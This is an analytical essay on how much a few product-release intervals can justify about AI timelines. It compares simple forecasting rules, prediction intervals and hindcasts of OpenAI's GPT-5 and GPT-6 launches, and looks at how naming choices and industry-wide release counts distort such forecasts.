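# What a handful of product-generation intervals can justify about AI timelines

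## The question and the simple forecasting rules

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI systems will reach some level of ability. Forecasters make them by surveying researchers, running prediction markets, modeling the growth of computing power, or extending a record of past progress. A popular, simple version of the last method uses product launches. The forecaster notes that a company released a few flagship models at certain intervals, each much better than the one before, and concludes that a model with a given ability will arrive by a given year. Such forecasts rest on few intervals, often only three or four.

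A well-known version appears in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a 2024 essay in the series Situational Awareness by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. OpenAI took four years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which Aschenbrenner likens to the distance between a preschooler and a smart high-schooler. He expects another jump of that size by 2027, and finds it "strikingly plausible" that models will by then do the work of an AI researcher. He also estimates that computing power for training and the efficiency of algorithms each grow by about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year. But to translate that growth into ability, he relies on a single example, the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

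The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours uses the same yardstick. The October 2026 version of its article *Will we have AGI by 2030?* says that by around 2028 companies could train a model with 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. That is about the same as the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The article extends several trends to forecast a digital worker that can do most virtual jobs by the early 2030s.

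### When it ships, how good it is, when it is good enough

Arguments of this kind mix up three forecasts: when the next product will be released, how capable it will be, and when some model will cross a threshold that people care about.

A release forecast concerns dates only. Its unit here is the product generation, a release that its maker presents as a full successor, such as GPT-5 after GPT-4. The release interval is the time between the first public releases of two successive generations. Both definitions take some judgement to apply. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, dates the start of that rollout to 3 September 2026, while some business and higher-paying customers got the model a day later, according to Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*. A day makes little difference to an interval of a year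 or more, but the choice of which releases count as generations matters far more. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that four laboratories released major models within 25 days in late 2025: Grok 4.1, Gemini 3, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. By the definition above, perhaps only Gemini 3 qualifies, so counting all such releases gives very different intervals from counting only full successors.

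A capability forecast predicts how good models will be. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many models on one scale and finds that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, close to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. OpenAI released those two models less than six months apart, so a step in product names is not equivalent to a year of progress on the trend. The paper extrapolates the trend to about 4.4 units by October 2028, but acknowledges that it may already have changed. Such forecasts can be badly wrong over short periods. In August 2025 the 80,000 Hours article's author predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 percent in 2030, but models had saturated the benchmark by September 2026.

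A threshold forecast gives the date on which a model first reaches a capability threshold, a defined level of performance. The product-launch method derives this date from the other two forecasts and a count of the generations still required. Suppose the threshold lies 6 points above today's best model on some scale. If each generation adds 2 points and takes 18 months, reaching the threshold takes three generations, or four and a half years. If the gain per generation could instead be anywhere from 1.5 to 3 points and the interval anywhere from 12 to 24 months, it takes two to four generations, or two to eight years. The wait is uncertain by a factor of four because it depends on two inputs that are each uncertain by a factor of two.

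Aschenbrenner's essay contains a small forecast of this type. In 2024 the best score on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, was about 60 percent, and Aschenbrenner expected models to beat the benchmark "in the next generation or two". Models soon did, but they were outside the numbered GPT series. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, reached 70 percent in late 2024, which 80,000 Hours puts level with PhDs in each field, and o3 surpassed those PhDs about three months later. A forecast tied to the release of GPT-5 would have been too late. Counting generations assumes that a model in the series will be the first to reach the threshold, but a company can reach it first with a different kind of model.

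People also have to be able to agree that the threshold has been reached. OpenAI does not officially call GPT-6 Astra artificial general intelligence (AGI), but its president personally thinks "we're there" (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). Sarma and colleagues separate three events that the term can mean: a system with the ability exists, people use it widely, and it measurably changes the economy or society. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Wording alone can change a forecast by decades. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

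*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) formally requires a dated forecast to have a defined target, a quantity that measures progress, and a rule for deciding when a model has reached the target. Costa set out to build such a forecast but ended up auditing the records instead. Only seven of the 62 AI systems in the audit had both an estimate of training compute and a time horizon, which leaves a forecaster seven data points for predicting time horizon from compute. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model should complete with a given probability, usually 50 percent.

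### Three rules and one short series

Six releases give five intervals, and only four changes from one interval to the next. A claim that releases are speeding up or slowing down rests on those four changes, which are not independent. If the third release slips by half a year and the others keep their dates, the second interval grows and the third shrinks, which alters three of the four changes.

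Three simple rules cover most of what people do with such a series. The persistence rule forecasts that the next interval will equal the last one. The mean rule forecasts the average of all past intervals. The trend rule forecasts that intervals will keep changing by the same factor. For an invented company whose flagship products arrived 12, 16 and then 27 months apart, the persistence rule gives 27 months and the mean rule gives 55/3, or about 18.3. The intervals grew from 12 to 27 months in two steps, an average factor of √(27/12) = 1.5 per step, so the trend rule gives 27 × 1.5 = 40.5 months.

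| Rule | Next interval (months) | Wait for two more generations (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 18.3 | 36.7 |
| Persistence | 27 | 54 |
| Trend | 40.5 | 101.3 |

If the last product came out in January 2030, the three rules, using the same data and correct arithmetic, give mid-2031, spring 2032 and spring 2033 as the date of the next. For a threshold two generations away, the forecasts range from three years to more than eight.

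The middle interval, 16 months, has no effect on the trend forecast because the average factor depends only on the first and last intervals, however long the series is. The rule also assumes that intervals grow by a constant factor. If they grow by a constant number of months instead, the same data give a forecast of 34.5 months.

If the series is reversed to 27, 16 and 12 months, the mean is still 18.3 months, but persistence now gives 12 months and the trend rule gives 8. The next intervals on that trend are 5.3 and 3.6 months, and the infinite sequence of forecast intervals adds up to 24 months. If the trend continued, the company would release infinitely many generations within two years. A shrinking trend like this has to break at some point, but the series doesn't show when.

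Which rule is right depends on how the intervals come about. The teaching notes *Forecasting with moving averages* (Nau, 2014) describe the mean rule and the persistence rule (also called the random walk model) as two extremes. The mean rule assumes that every past value is an equally good guide and that the differences between them are accidents. The persistence rule assumes that each new value marks a real and lasting shift, which makes the older history worthless. A family of compromises between the two moves the old forecast some fraction of the way towards the latest observation. The fraction is the share of the latest surprise that the forecaster believes to be permanent. Three intervals are too few to determine it. Even with the 99 observations in Nau's worked example, the two extremes had almost the same typical error (121 and 122), and a compromise, the average of the last five values,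 did better at 102.

Forecasters who use the trend rule also assume that the change itself will continue. Duke University's *Simple forecasting models*, from the same course, warns that people see patterns in random series, as basketball fans see a "hot hand", and advises forecasters to bring in theory and outside information before they add a trend. Three numbers in a row are not a reason to expect a trend, but for AI models, outside information such as data-centre construction schedules or research budgets might be.

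A regime change is a lasting change in the process that generates a series. In a short series, it looks just like noise. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) reports that time horizons were doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with around 210 days historically, but that the data also fit a one-time jump when o3 came out, followed by a return to roughly the old pace. These two readings imply quite different forecasts.

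The natural way to choose between rules is to hindcast, which means applying each rule only to the data available at some past date and then scoring it on what followed. The Duke University notes call holding data back like this "probably the single most important diagnostic test of a model", though they treat large quantities of data as a luxury. With five intervals, the persistence and mean rules each get four scored forecasts, and their first forecasts are identical. The trend rule needs two intervals to start, so it gets only three scored forecasts, and a rule could win all three by luck.

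### The range for an average and the range for the next observation

Any of these forecasts should come with a range, and two kinds are easy to confuse. A confidence interval for the average shows how precisely the data estimate the long-run average wait between products. A prediction interval is meant to contain the next wait with a stated probability. The prediction interval is wider because individual waits vary around the average, so the next one would be uncertain even if the forecaster knew the average exactly.

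The invented series shows how much the uncertainty of the average differs from that of the next interval. Its mean is 18.3 months and its standard deviation, the typical distance of a value from the mean, is s = 7.8 months. With n = 3 intervals, the uncertainty of the average is s/√n, or 4.5 months. The uncertainty of the next interval also includes the ordinary scatter of single intervals, so it is s√(1 + 1/n), or 9.0 months. An 80 percent range extends 1.89 times the uncertainty on either side of the mean, where 1.89 is the value from Student's t distribution for a sample of three. The confidence interval for the average therefore runs from about 10 to 27 months, and the prediction interval for the next release from about 1 to 35 months. At 95 percent the multiplier is 4.3, and the lower limit of the prediction interval falls below zero, which would put the next product before the last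 one. This impossible result comes from assuming that intervals follow a symmetrical bell curve, and working with their logarithms avoids it.

More data narrows the confidence interval for the mean much more than the prediction interval for the next value. Nau (2014), *Review of basic statistics and the simplest forecasting model*, gives an example of 20 values with a mean of 96 and a standard deviation of 29. The standard error is 6.5 for the mean and 29.7 for a forecast of the next value. With unlimited data, the confidence interval would shrink to zero, but the prediction interval would still reflect the scatter of the process itself. Nau and many other writers also call the forecast range a "confidence interval", so readers can't tell from that label alone which kind of range a paper is reporting.

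Both calculations also assume that the model is correct. Nau adds the variance from scatter to the variance from estimating the mean, then points out that the sum leaves out model risk, the chance that the rule itself is wrong. That omission matters a good deal in the invented series, because the 80 percent prediction interval assumes that the mean rule holds and excludes the trend rule's forecast of 40.5 months. The University of Texas' *Using Statistics* explains that assuming a bell curve is also riskier when predicting one observation than when estimating an average, because averages of many values tend towards a bell shape even when the values themselves do not.

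### Why compare AI models with chips and aircraft

The AI series are too short to show which rule works, but older industries with longer records can help. Computer chips and aircraft are reasonable candidates because a few firms plan costly successive products years ahead, and the launch dates are on record. A hindcast applies each rule to only the three or four intervals a forecaster would have had at the time, then compares the forecast with what came next.

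Frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability available when they are released, have some of the same economics. 80,000 Hours cites a projection that training a model as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2 would cost about $10 billion. Frontier models also depend directly on chips. TSMC alone manufactures all the leading AI chips, which already take up around half of its most advanced capacity. If that share doubles again, AI growth will depend on how fast TSMC can build factories.

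The differences are still large. An AI company can retrain a model and replace it for every user within days, while an airliner maker cannot improve its whole fleet overnight. Software also spreads faster. Sarma and colleagues contrast ChatGPT, which had 100 million users within two months, with the electrification of American factories, which took two to four decades to raise productivity. They think historical analogies for AGI have limited value because nothing like it has happened before.

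AI ability also has no fixed unit like the mile per hour, which meant the same thing in 1970 as in 1930, and researchers replace their tests as models outgrow them. After METR, which measures time horizons, revised its test, Costa compared the seven models that had scores on both versions. One doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95 percent range from 1.02 to 1.39.

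## Forecasting GPT-5 and GPT-6 from earlier release dates

Aschenbrenner and 80,000 Hours both measure progress in steps between OpenAI's numbered GPT models. OpenAI has released six full generations, which gives five release intervals.

| Model | First release | Days since the previous generation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 11 June 2018 | – |
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | 248 |
| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | 469 |
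| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 1,020 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 877 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 392 |

The last three dates are firm. Guzman (2023) reported the GPT-4 launch on the day it happened, in *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*. OpenAI's *GPT-5 and the new era of work* (2025) is dated the day GPT-5 launched. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that the phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra began on 3 September 2026. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promised the model to paying users "over the coming days".

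The earlier dates require more judgement. OpenAI published the paper describing GPT-3 on 28 May 2020, but the background to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will OpenAI release a fifth generation of its generative pre-trained transformer model* puts the release in June. Using June would shift two of the intervals by up to a month.

The choice of release date matters more for GPT-2. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced "a successor to GPT", but OpenAI withheld the trained model for fear of misuse and released a much smaller one instead. The full model followed on 5 November 2019. Using that date instead of the announcement date makes the first three intervals 512, 205 and 1,020 days rather than 248, 469 and 1,020, so they no longer rise steadily.

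### The forecasts of December 2023

At the end of 2023 there were four models and three intervals between them. That December, a forecaster on an online forum noticed that the intervals had about doubled each time, from 8 months to 15 to almost 34. If the doubling continued, GPT-5 would arrive at the beginning of 2029. The forecaster admitted that this was a naive extrapolation from very few data points, and compared it with much earlier forecasts from two prediction sites. Metaculus, which pools its users' forecasts, had a median date of September 2024 for the announcement of GPT-5. Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, gave a 62 percent chance that GPT-5 would come out before 2025.

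The same post mentioned in passing that GPT-5 would arrive by the end of 2025 if it took as long as GPT-4 had, which is the persistence rule's forecast. Averaging the three intervals gives 579 days. The intervals grew by a factor of √(1,020/248) = 2.03 per step, so the trend rule gives 1,020 × 2.03, or about 2,069 days, a little less than the forecaster's own curve gives.

| Forecast available in December 2023 | Date for GPT-5 | Error |
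|---|---|---|
| Metaculus median | September 2024 | about 11 months early |
| Mean rule | 13 October 2024 | 298 days early |
| Persistence rule | 28 December 2025 | 143 days late |
| Trend rule | 11 November 2028 | 1,192 days late |
| Doubling, as drawn in the post | early 2029 | about 3.4 years late |

Persistence came closest. Manifold's forecast was a probability, so it needs a different score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. Manifold gave 62 percent to something that did not happen, which scores 0.62² = 0.38, worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50 percent would have scored.

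Forecasters on the prediction sites were right that the doubling would stop. The post and its comments gave plausible reasons, including the surge of money and attention after ChatGPT and the fact that Google and other large competitors had begun competing seriously. One commenter added that OpenAI had held GPT-4 back for about eight months of safety testing, which made the last interval look longer than the underlying pace. OpenAI's own account mentions six months of work on aligning the model. This information, which a series of three numbers cannot contain, pointed in the right direction, but the forecasters gave it too much weight and their predictions were nearly a year early.

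Forecasters did correct themselves. Metaculus' *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023) opened the day after GPT-4 came out and drew 1,229 forecasters. Their final median was 14 August 2025, a week after the launch. The launch was close by then, so the small error doesn't show how well the same people forecast a generation two years ahead.

The persistence rule deserves little credit for coming within 143 days of GPT-5's launch. Its forecast of 1,020 days lay between the mean rule's 579 and the trend rule's 2,069, so it would have been the closest of the three for any interval from about 800 to 1,544 days, or any launch between late May 2025 and early June 2027. GPT-5 launched near the start of that two-year window. Had OpenAI launched it twelve weeks sooner, the mean rule would have been the closest, though the merits of both rules would have been the same.

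### The same rules and GPT-6

GPT-5's launch added a fourth interval, so a forecaster in August 2025 could run all three rules again. The persistence rule gave 877 days, or 1 January 2028. The average of the four intervals was 653.5 days, which gave 22 May 2027. The trend rule's growth factor had dropped to (877/248)^(1/3) = 1.52, which gave 1,336 days, or April 2029. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, before all three forecast dates.

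GPT-4 can serve as a third test, because two intervals were available by then. The table gives each rule's forecast in days, with its error in brackets.

| Generation | Actual interval | Persistence | Mean | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1,020 | 469 (−551) | 359 (−661) | 887 (−133) |
| GPT-5 | 877 | 1,020 (+143) | 579 (−298) | 2,069 (+1,192) |
| GPT-6 | 392 | 877 (+485) | 654 (+262) | 1,336 (+944) |

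Each rule was closest in one of the three tests. The average error was 393 days for persistence, 407 for the mean rule and 756 for the trend rule. The two-week difference between persistence and the mean rule is negligible, since both missed by more than a year on average. The trend rule looks worse, but its high average comes from two misses, both of which happened because the intervals stopped growing after GPT-4.

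A forecaster who chose the rule with the best record would have done badly on both GPT-5 and GPT-6. In December 2023, only GPT-4 allowed a comparison of all three rules, and the trend rule had come within 133 days of its release, much closer than the other two. The trend rule then missed GPT-5 by more than three years. By August 2025, the persistence rule had the lowest average error, 347 days over two tests, but it missed GPT-6 by 16 months, while the mean rule missed by less than nine. With so few trials, a rule's record mostly reflects whether the last interval happened to be long or short.

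Human forecasters did better than all three rules this time, whereas for GPT-5 the Metaculus median had beaten only the trend rule. In November 2025, a question about GPT-6 listed beside Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025) had a median of 9 March 2027, about six months too late. The middle half of the forecast ran from 26 September 2026 to 15 December 2027, so even its early end was three weeks after the launch. Only 16 people had answered, and they had nearly three months more information than a forecaster who applied the rules on the day GPT-5 came out.

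### A range for GPT-7

A prediction interval suits a forecast with errors like these better than a single date does. Calculating it from the logarithms of the waits between releases keeps it above zero, unlike the range in days for the invented company. It also treats a doubling and a halving of the wait as equally large departures, which seems reasonable for waits that have ranged from 248 to 1,020 days.

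Let x̄ be the mean and s the standard deviation of the natural logarithms of the n past intervals. Suppose these logarithms and the next one are independent draws from a single normal distribution with variance σ². The error in x̄ as an estimate of the distribution's mean has variance σ²/n, and the next logarithm varies around that mean with variance σ². These two errors are independent, so the difference between the next logarithm and x̄ has variance σ²(1 + 1/n).

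Nobody knows σ, so the forecaster substitutes s and takes the multiplier t from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The range for the next logarithm is then

x̄ ± t(n−1) × s × √(1 + 1/n)

The logarithms of the five GPT intervals are 5.513, 6.151, 6.928, 6.777 and 5.971. Their average is 6.268, which converts back to 527.4 days, and their standard deviation, s, is 0.584. The square root of 1 + 1/5 is 1.095. For an 80 percent range with four degrees of freedom, t is 1.533, so the range extends 1.533 × 0.584 × 1.095 = 0.981 on either side of the average. Adding 0.981 to a logarithm multiplies the original number by 2.667, so the range runs from 527.4/2.667 = 198 days to 527.4 × 2.667 = 1,407 days. For a 95 percent range, t is 2.776 and the factor is 5.91.

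These ranges start from 3 September 2026. By 5 December 2026, 93 days later, GPT-7 had still not launched. Under the formula, the chance of a launch within 93 days was 2.7 percent. To update the forecast, the forecaster removes that 2.7 percent from the distribution and scales up the rest to total 100 percent.

| Range for GPT-7 | Days after GPT-6 Astra | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent, on launch day | 198 to 1,407 | March 2027 to July 2030 |
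| 95 percent, on launch day | 89 to 3,116 | December 2026 to March 2035 |
| 80 percent, given no GPT-7 by day 93 | 222 to 1,427 | April 2027 to July 2030 |
| 95 percent, given no GPT-7 by day 93 | 136 to 3,170 | January 2027 to May 2035 |

Three months without GPT-7 move the median by less than two weeks, to late February 2028, because the formula assigned a low probability to a launch that early. A longer wait would shift the forecast more. If GPT-7 has still not appeared on 3 September 2027, a year after GPT-6 Astra, the median becomes July 2028 and the 80 percent range runs from October 2027 to May 2031. A forecaster who still quotes the launch-day range in late 2027 will be giving weight to dates that have already passed.

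If the forecaster knew that the centre was exactly 527 days and σ exactly 0.584, the 80 percent range would still be 249 to 1,115 days. The 95 percent range would shrink much more, from 89 to 3,116 days down to 168 to 1,657. A small sample therefore adds the most uncertainty at the extremes, which matter most to someone planning for an unusually early or late arrival.

The formula's 80 percent range would have contained the actual launch date in both of the earlier tests. The range for GPT-5, from three intervals, was 105 to 2,297 days, or June 2023 to June 2029. The range for GPT-6, from four, was 174 to 1,856 days, or January 2026 to September 2030. But the range for GPT-5 also contained every forecast in the December 2023 table, from September 2024 to early 2029, so it could not have resolved the disagreement between the forecasts in the forum post and on the prediction sites. Two successes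 are also poor evidence that the ranges contain the launch date 80 percent of the time, because a method whose ranges did so only half the time would pass two independent tests a quarter of the time.

All three simple rules give dates for GPT-7 inside the 80 percent range. Persistence gives 30 September 2027, the trend rule 16 November 2027 and the mean rule 26 April 2028. These dates are much closer together than the ones for GPT-5, which were spread over four years. This is mostly because the last interval happened to be 392 days, not far from the first one of 248, so the trend rule now gives growth of just 12 percent per generation. The rules' agreement adds no information about GPT-7, because they all use the same five numbers.

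News about OpenAI's plans might narrow the range if it included dates. 新智元's *GPT-6还没玩明白，OpenAI高管：八九成研究已押向GPT-7、GPT-8* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites Boris Power, OpenAI's head of applied research, as saying that 80 to 90 percent of the company's research is already on GPT-7, GPT-8 and later generations. This is compatible with a launch in 2027 or in 2029. It does show that work on several generations overlaps. With such overlap, a company could spend three years on each model and still release one every year, so the interval between two launches is not the time OpenAI needs to build a model.

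### What the order of the intervals can tell

A cruder argument gets a range without a bell curve. Suppose that the past intervals and the next one are exchangeable, which means that the same set of values was equally likely to arrive in any order. The longest of the n + 1 intervals is then equally likely to be in any of the n + 1 positions, so the chance that it is the newest is 1/(n + 1). The chance that the newest is the shortest is also 1/(n + 1). What remains, (n − 1)/(n + 1), is the chance that the next interval falls somewhere between the shortest and the longest so far. (This ignores ties.)

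With five intervals, the rank argument gives a one-in-six chance that the wait for GPT-7 exceeds 1,020 days, a one-in-six chance that it is shorter than 248, and a two-in-three chance that it falls in between, which would put the release between 9 May 2027 and 19 June 2029. The formula with logarithms gives the same range a probability of 66.8 percent, so assuming a bell curve makes very little difference in the middle of the distribution. The assumption matters further out. The rank argument cannot give an 80 percent range until there are nine intervals, or a 95 percent range until there are 39, which OpenAI would reach in about 2082 at its average pace so far.

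These odds also change as time passes. If 9 May 2027 passes without a GPT-7, the new interval can no longer be the shortest. That leaves five possible ranks, so the chance that it will be the longest rises from one in six to one in five.

The same reasoning shows that the evidence for doubling was weak in 2023. If three intervals are exchangeable, their six possible orders are equally likely, and only one rises throughout, so a steady rise occurs by chance one time in six. For a forecaster who would have been equally impressed by a steady fall, the chance of seeing either pattern is one in three. The near-exact doubling was more striking than a mere rise, but it depended on dating GPT-2 to February 2019.

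By September 2026 the last three intervals were 1,020, 877 and 392 days, each shorter than the one before. Applying the trend rule from GPT-3 onward gives a shrinking factor of 0.62 and a forecast of 243 days, or early May 2027. This is the reverse of the 2023 argument and uses the same number of intervals. It is arguably a little worse, since the forecaster has to leave out the first two intervals to see the pattern.

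Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence. The intervals may all be long because OpenAI is a slow company, or all short because it is a fast one, and the argument still holds. Exchangeability does require that the order of the intervals carry no information. A real trend violates this requirement. If each interval were twice as long as the last, the next one would always be the longest and so would never fall within the observed range.

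The estimate also fails if OpenAI's release pattern has changed. Suppose competition has pushed the company onto a roughly yearly cycle since 2025. The chance of a wait longer than 1,020 days would then be close to zero, not one in six. The three intervals before GPT-4 would be a poor guide because they date from when OpenAI was a research laboratory with few customers and hardly any direct competitors.

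A forecaster who believes the process has changed might keep only the intervals since GPT-4. That leaves two, of 877 and 392 days, and the formula then gives an 80 percent range from 69 days to 5,015, or nearly 14 years. Dropping the older data therefore makes the forecast vaguer. The forecaster could narrow the range with some outside reason to think the new pace is, say, one generation a year, but the forecast would then rest on that reason and not on the launch dates.

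### What OpenAI calls a new GPT

All of these calculations assume that OpenAI applies a consistent standard for what counts as a new GPT. The forecaster of December 2023 warned that this standard might change, and compared GPTs to iPhones. In the forecaster's view, as the differences between new iPhones shrank, Apple lowered its standard for what counts as a new one instead of waiting longer between releases.

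It is hard to say whether this happened with GPT-6. OpenAI presented it as a full generation. Fried reported that the company's president called it a "generational leap" and that the company described it as the product of its largest training run. In Franzen (2026), *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, the OpenAI researcher Aidan Clark says that the jump from the preceding model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to Astra was larger than the jump Sol had made. But Clark is comparing Astra with an update released eight weeks earlier, not with the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

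The benchmark scores OpenAI published at launch are no more decisive. On Terminal-Bench Science, Astra scored 64.6 percent against Sol's 22.4, which looks like a new generation. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, Astra scored 61.2 against Sol's 60.9, which looks like a minor update.

The series of six also leaves out a lot only because of how OpenAI named its models. It excludes GPT-3.5, which the public first used through ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a release many people regard as the start of the current AI boom. OpenAI described training GPT-3.5 as a first "test run" of the system it had rebuilt for GPT-4. Including GPT-3.5 splits the 1,020-day interval before GPT-4 into intervals of 916 and 104 days. Someone applying the persistence rule to that series in March 2023 would have expected the next model that June.

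GPT-4.5, the o-series reasoning models, and GPT-5.1 to 5.6 are missing too. GPT-4.5 is the most awkward omission. Oninvest's *A team of experts with doctoral degrees*, a news report from a small investor outlet, says that OpenAI designed the model as the fifth version but that it fell short of the company's goals. If that is correct, OpenAI changed the name because the results were disappointing, and the change added more than five months to the interval between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

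OpenAI could also have sold o1, released on 12 September 2024, as GPT-5. The company later listed the o-series' reasoning among the breakthroughs that GPT-5 united. The next table shows how accurate the December 2023 forecasts would have been if OpenAI had given the name to one of these models.

| Model that gets the name GPT-5 | Days after GPT-4 | Mean rule (579) | Persistence rule (1,020) | Trend rule (2,069) |
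|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, 12 September 2024 | 548 | 31 days late | 472 days late | 1,521 days late |
| GPT-4.5, 27 February 2025 | 716 | 137 days early | 304 days late | 1,353 days late |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 877 | 298 days early | 143 days late | 1,192 days late |

The mean rule forecasts best in the first two rows, and persistence does in the third. The models and their launch dates are the same in all three rows, and only the names assigned to them differ. With o1 as GPT-5, the Metaculus median of September 2024 would have been right to the month, and people would now cite it as a success for collective forecasting. The only result that holds in all three rows is that the trend rule fails.

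The inclusion rule also affects the forecast for the next generation. If the series includes every model that OpenAI set out to build as a new generation, whatever it ended up being called, and Oninvest is right about GPT-4.5, then the 877 days between GPT-4 and GPT-5 split into 716 and 161. The six intervals are then 248, 469, 1,020, 716, 161 and 392 days, and their geometric mean is 418 days instead of 527. The central date for the next generation, calculated as of the GPT-6 launch, moves from February 2028 to October 2027, and the 80 percent range becomes 142 to 1,229 days, or January 2027 to January 2030. The upper end of the range is now 8.6 times the lower end, instead of 7.1 times. The range is proportionally wider even with the extra interval because 161 days is an outlier in this series.

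Counting every numbered version changes the average interval far more. Seven versions followed GPT-5 (5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6 and GPT-6 Astra), so the same 392 days contain seven intervals averaging 56 days. Both counts are valid, but a forecaster who assumes that each of these updates is as large an advance as GPT-3 to GPT-4 will predict implausibly fast progress.

People who write forecasting questions have to deal with this in advance. In 2023, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 that year, and allowed for the model having another name. Any model that followed GPT-4 as a new generation would count, but an interim version such as GPT-4.5 would not. Under this rule the name doesn't matter, but someone still has to judge whether a model is a successor, and reasonable people could disagree about a model like o1.

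Traders can also bet on a model's name separately from its release. *GPT-6 Release Date Odds* (Hari, 2026) describes two contracts on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet real money on events. Each contract pays a dollar if the event happens, so its price in cents is roughly the probability in percent. On 2 September 2026, the day before the launch, the contract on OpenAI releasing Astra before 1 October traded at 98 to 99 cents, and the contract on a model "called GPT-6 or greater" by the same date traded at 87 to 89 cents. Traders were almost sure that the model would come out within weeks, but they saw about a one in ten chance that OpenAI would call it something else.

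## Shrinking gaps between model releases, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's numbered series offers only five intervals. Counting every company's models gives far more, and they seem to show a strong trend. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026), a newsletter essay, counts 67 flagship releases by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI between 14 March 2023 and 16 July 2026. The average gap between releases was 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. The essay extrapolates that trend to a new frontier model every day by 2029.

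### Three more halvings

The forecast amounts to halving the 8-day gap three times, to 4 days in 2027, 2 in 2028 and 1 in 2029. The gap has so far shrunk by 24 percent, 52 percent and 43 percent, so only one of the three changes was a halving. The trend rule uses the average yearly factor, (8/38)^(1/3) = 0.595. At that rate the gap takes four years instead of three to reach one day, which gives 2030, a date that also appears later in the essay. If every year repeated the slowest change, daily releases would begin in 2034.

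Much of the trend could arise without any company working faster. A company that releases a model every g days adds 1/g releases a day to the pool, and the pooled gap is one divided by the sum of these rates. If each company always released a model every 56 days, an industry that grew from two active companies to four and then seven would show pooled gaps of 28, 14 and 8 days, almost exactly Segreto's figures for 2024 to 2026.

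New companies did join in. The research group Epoch AI publishes model release dates and scores for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one capability score per model. The index has no xAI model before December 2024 and no Moonshot model before July 2025. Segreto calls the pooled trend "largely a composition effect" because of these new entrants.

The essay's own company figures suggest this is only about half right. Anthropic's average gap between releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in early 2026, and OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35. Their combined rate rose from 6.7 releases a year to 23, while the pool's rose from 12.6 to 45.6, so the two companies account for about half of the increase. The other half comes from newcomers and any speedup at the remaining five.

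### Anthropic and OpenAI separately

Segreto also extends the trends for each company, on which Anthropic would reach daily releases around 2031 and OpenAI in 2033. Extrapolating from Google's fastest year gives 2029, but its gap between releases widened in 2026, and on that trend it would never reach daily releases. Each of these forecasts rests on three yearly averages, the last covering only half a year.

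The averages rest on few gaps. Anthropic's 116 days for 2024 is the average of two, which are 112 and 124 days on Epoch AI's dates. The same dates reproduce the 55 and 29 days for the later years only if the 2025 average includes a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and gaps that span New Year count for neither year. One of those gaps, from October 2024 to February 2025, lasted 125 days, longer than any gap within either year. Counting each such gap in the year it ended changes Anthropic's averages from 116, 55 and 29 days to 112, 66 and 36.

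Deciding what counts as a flagship is also difficult. Segreto writes that Meta had shipped no frontier language model since April 2025. But Epoch AI gives Meta's Muse Spark, released on 8 April 2026, a slightly higher score than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Segreto's average for Anthropic appears to include.

A stricter count includes only models that beat the previous best score on the index, which excludes small and cheap models. The table applies this test to each company's own best score and to the best score from any company. Each wait between record-setting models is counted in the year it ended. The last column also includes the wait still in progress when Epoch AI drew its data on 1 September 2026, using its length up to that date.

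| Average days between new best scores | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to 16 July | 2026 with the unfinished wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 147 | 80 | 49 | at least 56 |
| OpenAI | 129 | 72 | 44 | at least 66 |
| Any company | 107 | 51 | 45 | at least 53 |

Both companies improved on their own best more often in 2025 than in 2024. OpenAI's average gap shortened again in 2026, but most of that further speed-up disappears if the average includes the 131 days since GPT-5.5 Pro. Across all companies, a new record has been set about every seven weeks since the start of 2025. The average gap in 2024 was 107 days, mainly because GPT-4 had held the record for 352 days. Without that gap, the average would be 58 days.

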